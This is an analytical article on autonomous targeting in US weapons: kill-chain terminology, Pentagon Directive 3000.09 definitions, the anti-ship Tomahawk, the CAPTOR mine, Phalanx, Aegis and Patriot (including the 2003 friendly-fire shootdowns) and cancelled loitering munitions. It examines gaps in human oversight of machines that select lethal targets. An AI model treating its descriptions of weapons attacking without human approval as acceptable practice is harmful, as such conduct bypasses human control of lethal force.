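# Autonomous targeting in the US military: anti-ship missiles, submarine-hunting ships and human oversight

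## The 2016 claim and the terms needed to judge it

On 25 October 2016 the New York Times published *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, an article about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human direction once switched on. Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) wrote that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) had put artificial intelligence at the centre of its strategy. They also wrote, in a passage that the civil liberties group Statewatch reprinted under the same title, that the Pentagon "has tested missiles that can decide what to attack" and has built ships that hunt enemy submarines and stalk them over thousands of miles "without any help from humans".

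The missile that best fits this description is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, and the ship is Sea Hunter, a 132-foot vessel that sails without a crew. Both had precedents. Since the early 1980s, US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and dozens of other militaries have fielded weapons with some autonomy.

The sentence's claim about missiles concerns choosing what to attack, while its claim about ships concerns finding a submarine, keeping up with it and navigating on the way. The claim about ships leaves open who would order an attack on the submarine. Grammatically, "without any help from humans" applies only to the ships, though a reader could easily apply it to the missiles too. One of the two reporters had written something similar about a missile two years earlier, in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to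 Kill* (Markoff, 2014), which described a test in which a missile lost contact with its operators and then picked one of three ships.

### The steps of an attack

"Decide what to attack" covers several jobs. An attack can be divided into six steps: detect (notice that something is there), classify (work out what it is), select (settle on it as the object to attack), authorise (give permission), strike, and assess (find out what the strike did). Military writers call this sequence the kill chain, though they divide it in different ways.

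A pilot might fire a missile at one of three ships: a destroyer, a supply ship or a ferry. A person or a machine could do each of the six jobs.

| Step | If a person does it | If a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A crew member notices three marks on the aircraft's radar screen | The missile's seeker, the sensors and software with which it finds and follows a target, picks up three ships after launch |
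| Classify | An analyst studies pictures and names the three ships | Software compares each ship's outline with a stored library |
| Select | The pilot chooses the destroyer | Software chooses the ship that best fits a stored description |
| Authorise | A commander gives permission by radio | Software releases the weapon when preset conditions hold |
| Strike | An operator steers the missile by camera | The seeker guides the missile to the hull |
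| Assess | A second crew flies past and looks | Software compares images from before and after |

The rows are largely independent of one another. With many guided missiles, people do every step up to and including authorisation, and the machine carries out the strike. By contrast, the Phalanx searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without an operator's input during the engagement, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study (Sari, 2026).

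Selection is the hardest row to assign. Suppose the pilot launches with an instruction that amounts to "a destroyer of this class, somewhere in this square of sea". If only one of the three ships fits, the description already identifies it, and the software only has to recognise it. If two fit, the software has to choose between them, and the pilot may not learn which one it chose until after the hit.

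Machines can also influence the choice of target before a weapon is launched. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), former Pentagon policy advisers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn separate three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon. Some militaries now use software in the targeting process to recommend targets to commanders. This software is not a weapon, and people still decide what to do with its recommendations, but it has already narrowed the options they consider.

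### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses three phrases. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot attack until a person acts. With a *human on the loop*, the system can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a similar definition, in which the operator oversees the weapon and can override it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system attacks and nobody supervises it after activation.

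The phrases are handy but imprecise, starting with the word "acts". The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, seen by Bloomberg reporters, describes human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", according to their article *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. Someone initiates the use of nearly every weapon, though. A person who launches a drone to roam for hours and hit whatever radar it finds has initiated an action, yet few people would call that being in the loop. The phrase distinguishes one kind of system from another only if the human's act is approving a particular target.

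None of the three phrases appears in the glossary of the Pentagon's rules. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and commentators keep citing a nonexistent American requirement for a human in the loop.

### The Pentagon's two categories

When the New York Times article appeared, the rules in force were those in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Engaging a target means attacking it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. A weapon's category helps determine whether it needs a special review by senior officials.

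Three things in these definitions are easy to miss.

A weapon can still count as autonomous even if a person can intervene in its operation. The glossary expressly includes human-supervised weapons, those with a human on the loop, as long as they can select and engage targets without further human input.

The Pentagon's directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, provided that a human decides which targets or groups of targets to engage. If a commander selects all three ships in the example as one group and the missile then goes for the destroyer, the missile has decided what to attack in the everyday sense, but it can still be semi-autonomous under the directive. The newspaper's sentence about missiles could therefore be true even if the Pentagon was also correct not to call the weapon autonomous.

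The definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon *can* do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what somebody *intends* it to do. A machine that can choose targets, but is meant only for targets a person has chosen, therefore seems to satisfy both. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each target. On that account, the Altius is used as a semi-autonomous weapon although it could be an autonomous one, and nobody could tell which by inspecting the hardware.

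#### Why a homing missile is semi-autonomous

Nobody steers a "fire and forget" missile after launch, but the Pentagon classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, even when their seekers find the target only in flight, on the reasoning that a human still chooses the target. The seeker can detect targets only within a limited area of sea or sky, which the directive calls its acquisition basket. Crews are supposed to use tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the selected target is the only object in the basket when the seeker switches on. If a pilot selects a destroyer and nothing else is in the basket, any ship the seeker finds is the one the pilot chose.

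The probability that the missile hits the ship the pilot chose depends on the circumstances of each shot, and the directive sets no figure for it. In open ocean, with a fresh position report, a hit on the chosen ship may be close to certain. In a busy strait, with an old report, all three ships may be in the basket, and the missile may hit a different ship from the destroyer the pilot chose.

Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive under the Biden administration, openly acknowledges how little supervision a semi-autonomous weapon requires. In an interview with Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), he described a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place and fires a missile that homes on radars. The missile turns on its seeker in flight, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz counts the missile as semi-autonomous even though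 no one controls it after launch and the radar might be on the roof of a school.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, also detects and destroys radars, and Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The two weapons end their flights in much the same way, but Horowitz's pilot has a particular radar in mind at launch, while someone who launches a Harpy sends it to search for any radar that might turn up.

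#### Why a crewless ship without weapons falls outside

Both definitions cover only weapon systems, and the Pentagon excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms" from the directive. A ship that plots its own course, avoids traffic and follows a submarine for weeks may be autonomous in the sense engineers use, but it is not an autonomous weapon unless it is armed. Sea Hunter carried no weapons when, as the Center for Public Integrity reported, it sailed by itself from Hawaii to California.

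The exclusion is sound, but an unarmed ship can still carry out the first steps of another platform's attack. If it reports a submarine's position to an armed aircraft, it has detected, and perhaps classified, the target that the aircraft's crew then selects.

### The argument over the word "select"

The Pentagon's scheme depends on the verb "select", which has no agreed meaning. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the capacity to select a target without human intervention is the core of the definition. His longer study sets out two readings. In the first, selection includes both the operator's choice of a category ("destroyers of this class") and the machine's search for a ship that fits it, so people and machines always share it. In the second, selection is only the machine's final step from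 that category to a particular ship, which makes selection fully automatic but leaves out the human contribution.

Sari thinks the word is inadequate on either reading. Armies treat selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in stages, and a weapon in flight performs only the late stages. He would base definitions on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right for the three ships, where "the missile selected the destroyer" and "the pilot selected the destroyer" can both fairly describe the same flight.

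In 2012 the Pentagon defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier text, defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". The new word sounds less like a decision and more like recognition, which seekers do routinely. The same glossary still allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify *potential* targets, so the line between what the machine may do and what the operator must do now rests largely on the words "for engagement".

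Human Rights Watch's *Review 2023 US Policy Autonomy Weapons Systems* (2023) called some of the new definitions and terms problematic. The revised policy also replaced "human operator" with "operator". This changes little, though it looks alarming, because the glossary still describes an operator as a person.

Tan's complaint concerns groups of targets. He wrote after the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, and he wanted it updated but not wholly rewritten. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The question is whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A human selected the group, but it no longer exists as anyone saw it, so in Tan's view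 the chain of human judgment has arguably broken. The problem is at least as serious at sea, where a warship making 30 knots covers ten nautical miles in twenty minutes.

Tan infers from the Pentagon's examples, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", that very broad classes might not count as a group. The directive's 2023 glossary explicitly excludes them, and even excludes a specific type, such as one model of tank. The 2012 text had no such entry, so in 2016 the directive did not settle whether "any destroyer of this class" was a group that an operator could select. Neither version resolves Tan's example of scattered tanks.

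Diplomats have not settled the definition either. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari calls this wording a mixed success that leaves key questions open, and notes that, read literally, it could include separate sensors that feed a weapon. On that reading, which is broader than the Pentagon's definition, an unarmed ship that tracks submarines might count as part of an autonomous weapon if the rest of the chain ran without people.

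*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, pointing out that "select and engage" is broad enough to cover ordinary equipment that has existed for decades. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

### Five questions to ask of any system

It is useful to ask how autonomous a system is only if the question is split into parts that the evidence can answer. Five parts are enough for missiles, guns and crewless ships.

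1. Who set the type of target? In nearly all cases it is a person, who gives the system a description to match before it starts. The widespread assumption among lawyers, Sari reports, is that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets.
2. Who set the search area, and how large is it? A small box around a ship that someone has just seen leaves the software little to choose from. A whole strait leaves it a good deal.
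3. Who picked the individual target? This is where the pilot with three ships and the pilot with a description part company, and where a selected group can hide a choice made by software.
4. Who chose the moment of launch? A person may release each shot, or may switch on a system that fires when its sensors report a threat.
5. Who can recall the weapon, and until when? That takes a data link, the radio connection through which people can send a weapon new information or orders after launch, and it takes someone who knows enough about what the weapon has found to want it back. Distance or jamming can cut the link in mid-flight, and what the weapon does then depends on choices that people made before they launched it.

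## American weapons that searched for their own targets, 1970s to 2000s

American forces had weapons with autonomous functions long before the Pentagon wrote a policy on them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts that history at about eight decades (CNAS, 2021). Most of these weapons homed in on targets a person had already found, but the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was designed to search for its target. The US Navy put it on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a history by the U.S. Naval Institute. Crews were to fire it at ships far beyond the range of their own radar, and the missile would start searching when it reached the target area.

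### Why the anti-ship Tomahawk had to search

According to Holland's *Outlaw Shark*, a major warship could detect other ships out to about 30 nautical miles, and a submarine could detect them out to about 10. In 1971 Soviet ships with long-range missiles began to worry American admirals in the Mediterranean, and the Navy wanted to hit those ships from well beyond its own detection ranges. Its first missile for this, the Harpoon, flew to the target's reported position, switched on its radar and attacked what it found, with no further action by the ship that fired it. Early versions reached only about 60 miles, so the target had little time to move while the missile was in the air.

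The Tomahawk lacked that safeguard. Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, increased the planned range from 140 miles to more than 300 nautical miles, partly because Soviet anti-ship missiles could reach 250 miles. The target had more time to move during a longer flight, so the missile needed a routine to search for it at the end. Locke modeled this search on the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway. In 1975 the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked out the search patterns.

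The size of the problem follows from a short sum. Commander Cuccias, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) (OTH stands for "over the horizon"), drew a circle around the last reported position. Its radius was the error in that report plus the target's speed multiplied by the delay. For a missile, the delay has two parts: the age of the report at launch and the time in flight. In symbols:

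radius = *e* + *v* × (*t* + *d*/*V*)

Here *e* is the position error, *v* the ship's speed, *t* the age of the report, *d* the distance to the target and *V* the missile's speed.

The reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* lists a speed of 880 km/h and a range of 460 km for the anti-ship version, so a flight to maximum range takes about 31 minutes. A target ship moving at 30 knots covers 29 km in that time. Even if the firing crew had a perfect report of the target's position at the moment of launch, they would not know which way it went afterwards, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres, roughly the area of Luxembourg.

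| Age of the report at launch | Time the ship has had to move | Radius of the circle | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 31 minutes | 29 km | 2,650 sq km |
| 20 minutes | 51 minutes | 48 km | 7,100 sq km |
| 30 minutes | 61 minutes | 57 km | 10,100 sq km |
| 80 minutes | 111 minutes | 103 km | 33,400 sq km |

A half-hour delay doubles the radius and nearly quadruples the area. A 10 km error in the reported position would increase the area in the 30-minute case from 10,100 to about 14,000 square kilometres.

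The delays in the table are realistic for the time. Hess and Holland write in *Before and After Outlaw Shark* that in the exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s, reports typically took 20 minutes or more to reach the firing ship, and new ones came only once or twice an hour. In the table's last row, the crew's latest report took 20 minutes to arrive, and the next hourly report is now due.

The circles, however, mark only the farthest a ship could have gone. Few ships run at 30 knots for two hours in the direction an enemy least expects, and a ship at 15 knots could be in only a quarter of the area. Navy computers also projected each ship's position from earlier reports of its course and speed, so the crew knew where in the circle to look first.

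### How the missile searched

In 1976, before the missile entered service, Congress gave the Navy a year to present a plan for targeting it or risk losing the programme's money. The plan the Navy presented the next year relied on combining reports from many sources. The Navy tested such techniques in Outlaw Shark, a series of trials in which a headquarters in Naples condensed intelligence from satellites and other distant sensors and sent it to a submarine. At best, the data reached the submarine six minutes after the detection.

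The missile first searched for a ship in December 1976. It flew 175 nautical miles towards the target, then another 173 in a search pattern before finding it 240 miles from the launch point. The whole path was about 45 per cent longer than a straight line. Holland calls this the first long flight by an anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller.

In service, the crew chose the target ship and software did much of the planning. Hatch, Luber and Walker describe in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory* how the ship's weapon control system assembled a picture of the traffic beyond the horizon, selected search patterns to suit it and computed the probability of success. The missile then flew out on its own. Some distance short of the target's expected position, it began to weave from side to side so that its seeker swept a wider band of sea. A passive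 receiver searched for enemy radar emissions, while the missile's own radar, adapted from the Harpoon's, locked on to a ship. The missile then dropped close to the waves and flew toward the ship, sometimes climbing briefly to get a better fix.

The radar could detect a ship but gave little indication of whose it was. The passive receiver was supposed to help by detecting emissions typical of the intended target, which worked only if the target's radar was on. *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, mentions reports that the receiver was wired to recognise one particular radar, carried by the Soviet Moskva class of helicopter carriers. The post calls this odd because the Soviet Union built only two ships of that class.

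Cuccias doubted the whole approach and asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea. He recalled the hunt for the German battleship *Bismarck* in 1941, when British ships trained their guns on the American cutter *Northland* after mistaking it for an escort. The British could see the ship, but they recognised it only at the last moment. Cuccias proposed sending a drone to find the target and inspect it by camera before anyone launched a Tomahawk. The drone would stay up for almost nine hours, and a crewed aircraft would relay its pictures from a safe distance. He admitted the method would fail in a storm or in a search area with a hundred ships.

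The blog Naval Gazing gives figures from a 1980s simulation that support him. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, which leaves 61 that presumably hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90 per cent to hit the original target, but only 12 per cent did. The blog, which drew most of its material on targeting from a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, does not say how many neutral ships the simulation contained, so the share of neutral ships hit should not be used to predict what would happen at sea. The 53 hits on other enemy ships are more revealing because the missile, not the crew, had selected which ship to attack, though a commander in a general war might have been quite happy with those hits.

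The weapon is hard to classify under the Pentagon's later definitions. Its crews intended to hit a particular ship, which suggests it was semi-autonomous. But that category assumes the seeker is likely to find only the chosen ship. Nobody could guarantee that, because the search area covered several thousand square kilometres and sensors missed some of the traffic in it.

### Why the Navy withdrew it

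The Navy took all its anti-ship Tomahawks off warships in 1994 and later converted them to other versions, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). There are two accounts of why.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, the anti-ship Tomahawk's weakness was targeting. The fleet could not reliably identify ships several hundred miles away, and the missile was subsonic, so a fast ship could move a long way before the missile arrived. Hess and Holland describe the same weaknesses in the early years but add that the Navy largely fixed them. From the mid-1980s, a better satellite system reported friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown ships, and it cut the delay to seconds. By the time the fleet had the full set of receivers, the Soviet navy had pulled back from distant waters, and the U.S. Navy had converted most of its Tomahawks to land-attack weapons.

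The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Even with instant reports, a crew could do no better than the first row of the table. The missile had no data link, so nobody could correct its aim during those 31 minutes, and the target could end up anywhere in a circle of 2,650 square kilometres. That weakness was tolerable while a large Soviet fleet was at sea. The missile became harder to justify once the fleet had gone and the land-attack version had proved itself against Iraq in 1991. Neither account mentions any objection in principle to a missile that found its own target.

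### The CAPTOR mine

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a mine that the Navy introduced at the end of the 1970s to block deep channels that Soviet submarines used. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid it, and it sat moored near the sea floor, listening. When the sounds matched those of a submerged submarine, the capsule opened and released a Mark 46 torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and attacked.

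People decided where to lay the mine and when to arm it. It then detected, classified and attacked targets on its own, possibly weeks later, with no one monitoring it. According to published descriptions, it could tell submarines from surface ships and ignored surface ships, including merchant ships. Telling a Soviet submarine from a British one is much harder, so the safe way to protect friendly submarines was to keep them out of the area.

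CAPTOR was more autonomous than the anti-ship Tomahawk on two of the five questions that apply to any such system, because the crew had no individual target in mind and the mine determined when to attack. Neither weapon could be recalled. Yet the mine attracted far less argument. Navies had long treated mines as a separate kind of weapon with its own law, and the 2012 directive excludes them. The mine also stayed in one spot, and its torpedo could attack only what came within a short distance, whereas the Tomahawk flew hundreds of kilometres across the sea without certainty about what it would hit.

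### Automatic modes: Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The services moved towards automating missile defence because a missile skimming the waves may leave a crew only seconds to respond. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, place such defences in the human-on-the-loop category. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* summarises their reasoning that the weapon will not work unless it fires faster than a person can react. The 2012 directive exempted most supervised defences of this kind from its special review.

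The Phalanx gun is the simplest of the three American examples. In automatic mode, its radar detects objects approaching the ship within set limits of speed and direction, and the gun fires at them. It does not check approaching objects for an identity code. The crew therefore controls it mainly by deciding whether and where to switch on automatic mode, with the gun restricted to safe directions.

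In February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, strips of metal foil that confuse radar, after an alarm about an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic target-acquisition mode. It targeted the chaff and fired, and several rounds struck the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

Aegis, which entered service on the cruiser *Ticonderoga* in 1983, links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. Its settings range from requiring an operator to order each shot to an automatic mode called Auto-Special. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any track that meets conditions the captain has approved in advance, unless someone stops it. These conditions, which crews call doctrine statements, can specify speed, height, heading and area. A captain can reserve the automatic mode for sea-skimming missiles and require a human order against aircraft.

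People were making the decisions in the worst accident involving Aegis. In July 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Pentagon found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. The captain gave the order to fire based on their reports.

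Patriot is the US Army's counterpart on land, a radar and missile launchers that defend an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies each object the radar tracks and recommends engagements, and an operator launches the missiles. In automatic mode, the computer also launches the missiles unless an operator intervenes. The Army built the automatic mode mainly for ballistic missiles, which fall so fast that operators have little time to decide.

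### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The two shootdowns differ in a way that is relevant to claims about human control.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. The board of inquiry's findings, which the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004 as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, attributed the accident to many causes.

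The first problem was that the Patriot software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They were based on many such weapons from around the world, far more than the threat from Iraq required, so a descending jet could satisfy them. The rules of engagement for such missiles were not robust enough to catch the mistake. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment and had limited information about the wider air traffic.

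A person was in the loop throughout, but the crew had about a minute and accepted the computer's mistaken classification of the aircraft. The board found that the crew were fully trained, but to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. It thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

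The following day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired a missile at the source, a Patriot radar, damaging it but hurting nobody.

On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The official investigation concluded that operators had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says that crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. When a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screen, a controller at headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready the computer could fire without further human action, and it did.

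Before that launch, too, someone had given the order to make ready. That order would count under a loose definition of "human in the loop", although it was not a decision to shoot.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles definite successes and the ninth a probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same weeks, and with that many friendly aircraft passing in front of the radars, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The board criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, along with training that taught operators to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war the crews were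 in. It called for more operator involvement and control, which meant changing the displays, software and training.

That remedy is sound but limited. A second operator looking at the same wrong label would not have made the Tornado's crew any safer, because the battery's operators lacked independent information and the habit of doubting their computer.

### Loitering weapons that the services cancelled

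The services tried to build weapons that could search for vehicles or radars on land. One was the Army's Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology submunition, a small guided munition that a larger missile would release. It combined acoustic and infrared sensors to search an area several miles wide for motorised targets, according to the National Academies Press. The Army planned a version of the missile that would carry six submunitions up to 190 miles. People would choose a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition would pick a vehicle within it. The Army never fielded that version, CNAS reports.

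A loitering weapon can also stay in the air until a target appears. The United States developed three but put none into service.

Tacit Rainbow was a small American jet-powered drone of the 1980s, similar to Israel's Harpy. An aircraft would release it towards enemy air defences, where it would circle and search for radars of types stored in its memory. If an operator switched off his radar to hide it, the drone could go back to waiting. The drone selected which radar to attack, within the types and area that people had chosen. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991, when budgets were shrinking. The recorded reasons were rising cost and technical trouble.

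The Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was meant to do the same with vehicles, which is much harder because a tank does not broadcast its presence. This winged munition scanned the ground with a laser, built up a three-dimensional shape of each object and compared it with stored models of tanks, missile launchers and other targets. It could select which vehicle to attack and how to detonate its warhead. The Air Force let the project lapse in the mid-2000s. Writers on autonomous weapons often suggest that commanders were uneasy about letting it attack without approval, and developers did work on adding a data link. Doubts about control therefore plausibly contributed to the project's end, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence of cost and performance problems in the other two programmes.

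The Army's Loitering Attack Missile used a similar laser seeker. It was designed to launch from a box of launchers on the ground, search for perhaps half an hour and attack a vehicle that matched one in its library. Soldiers would be able to redirect it through a data link. The Army set it aside to concentrate on a simpler missile for the same launcher. In 2010 it cancelled the launcher programme too, after the simpler missile hit only two of six targets in a trial and its price rose to several hundred thousand dollars each. Cost and performance are enough to explain that decision, without ethical concerns.

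The balance between automation and human control also shifted back and forth in missiles with fixed aim points. After losing an aircraft over Lebanon, the Navy replaced the Harpoon's radar with an infrared camera and a two-way data link so that a person could guide the new missile, known as SLAM, to its target. The National Academies Press volume describes plans to add automatic target recognition to SLAM's successor later. In 1994 the Navy began work on a Tomahawk that could attack both ships and land targets, and considered both a seeker that would acquire targets autonomously and a link for redirecting the missile in flight. It cancelled that version in May 1996 as too expensive.

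The cheaper Tomahawk that replaced it entered service in 2004. Through a satellite link, operators could redirect it to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates. It could also circle an area and transmit pictures while they decided, but it could not hunt a moving ship. In 2016 the U.S. Naval Institute's history still described the Tomahawk as strictly a land-attack weapon. By then the Pentagon was developing the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile to attack ships at a distance again.

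## The Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons

When the Navy took the anti-ship Tomahawk off its warships in 1994, the Pentagon had no general policy on weapons that find their own targets. It adopted one on 21 November 2012, when Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons.

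### Why the Pentagon wrote it

The drafting took about 18 months. In the spring of 2011 the Pentagon brought together a group of officers and civilians to work on a policy, according to *US killer robot policy*, an article by Mark Gubrud for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which favours a ban. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the group, according to the introduction to his commentary on the directive, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023).

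The US military had fewer than 50 crewless aircraft in 2000 and more than 7,000 in 2010, according to *No One at the Controls* (Thurnher, 2012). Thurnher, an Army lawyer, expected pressure to give them more autonomy because each one needed scores of people to operate it, an enemy could jam its satellite link, and combat might become too fast for human controllers. He also wrote that the United States was committed, "at the moment", to keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting, partly because nobody was sure that a machine could lawfully make such decisions.

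Military lawyers had doubted for years that they could approve an autonomous weapon. The ICRAC article describes a 2003 meeting at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers did not think they ever could. John Canning, a Navy scientist who was trying to break the deadlock, suggested letting machines attack equipment but not people. One of the 2012 directive's exemptions makes a similar distinction.

Carter had also commissioned a study by the Defense Science Board, which complained in 2012 of "material obstacles" to the acceptance of autonomy inside the Pentagon. He may therefore have meant the directive to clear the way for autonomous weapons as well as to control them. Its stated purpose is narrower. The directive aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that operators did not intend to hit.

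The directive came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Gubrud (2012) read the directive as a cold rejection of that call, although the Pentagon had started work on it long before the report appeared.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The central rule requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise what the Department of Defense calls "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

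The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who must exercise the judgment and when. A commander who approves a mission hours in advance might satisfy the requirement, and so might an operator who approves each shot. Some journalists took the phrase as a promise that a person would make every decision to kill. *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, immediately questioned whether the text was that clear.

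Horowitz takes the phrase to mean that an accountable person must make an informed decision before force is used. His example is the Phalanx gun, which a commander authorises to protect the ship and an operator switches to automatic mode. He applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that searches for its target with image-recognition software and that nobody can overrule after launch. In his view, people have exercised judgment because one person has authorised the use of force and another has fired the missile. On this reading, people can finish exercising judgment before the weapon has detected anything.

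American officials have opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer. Horowitz explains that the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The directive's looser wording is practical because one standard has to cover both a gun that reacts in seconds and a missile that flies for half an hour. It also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that any weapon fails to meet the standard.

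### Testing and controls

The rules require engineers to check a weapon's hardware and software, and the services to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or prompt a person for further input.

This limits how long a missile may search for a target. Scharre points out that the 2012 text did not limit the area it may search, and that the Pentagon added such a limit in 2023.

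After a software change, testers must confirm that the safety features still work and must test any new state in which the weapon can operate. Operators must have controls they can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive's definition of failure is broad and includes human error, jamming, decoys and misunderstandings between people and machines. It would probably cover the 2003 incident in which a Patriot crew accepted a wrong label from the computer and shot down a British Tornado.

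In the ICRAC article, Gubrud objects that neither mathematical analysis nor field trials can find every software fault, and that enemies will look for the ones that remain. That is true, though it applies to any complicated weapon.

### Weapons that need no special review

Whether a weapon needs approval from senior officials depends on how the services intend to use it. Three kinds go through only the ordinary process for developing and buying weapons:

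- semi-autonomous weapons, which may use lethal force against any target, including people, that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers, provided they do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

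The exemption for supervised defence fits the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Without it, the Pentagon would have needed special approval for the kind of defence its ships had relied on since the 1980s. The condition about humans evidently concerns what the weapon aims at, since Aegis in automatic mode can shoot down a crewed aircraft.

The requirement for people on the spot is easier to explain, because a crew beside the weapon can physically shut it down if its software fails or an enemy hacks it. Scharre and Horowitz, who make this point, concede that the crew may be too late to stop the first wrong shot. The 2012 text would have required senior approval to put a gun with an automatic mode on a crewless ship, even if the gun only defended the ship. The 2023 rewrite removed that requirement.

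#### When the data link fails

The rules also bar semi-autonomous weapons on crewless aircraft, ships and vehicles from attacking targets on their own when communications fail or deteriorate, unless an authorised operator has already selected those targets. For example, if an operator orders a drone to sink a particular missile boat and the enemy then jams the link, the drone may finish that attack but may not switch to a second boat.

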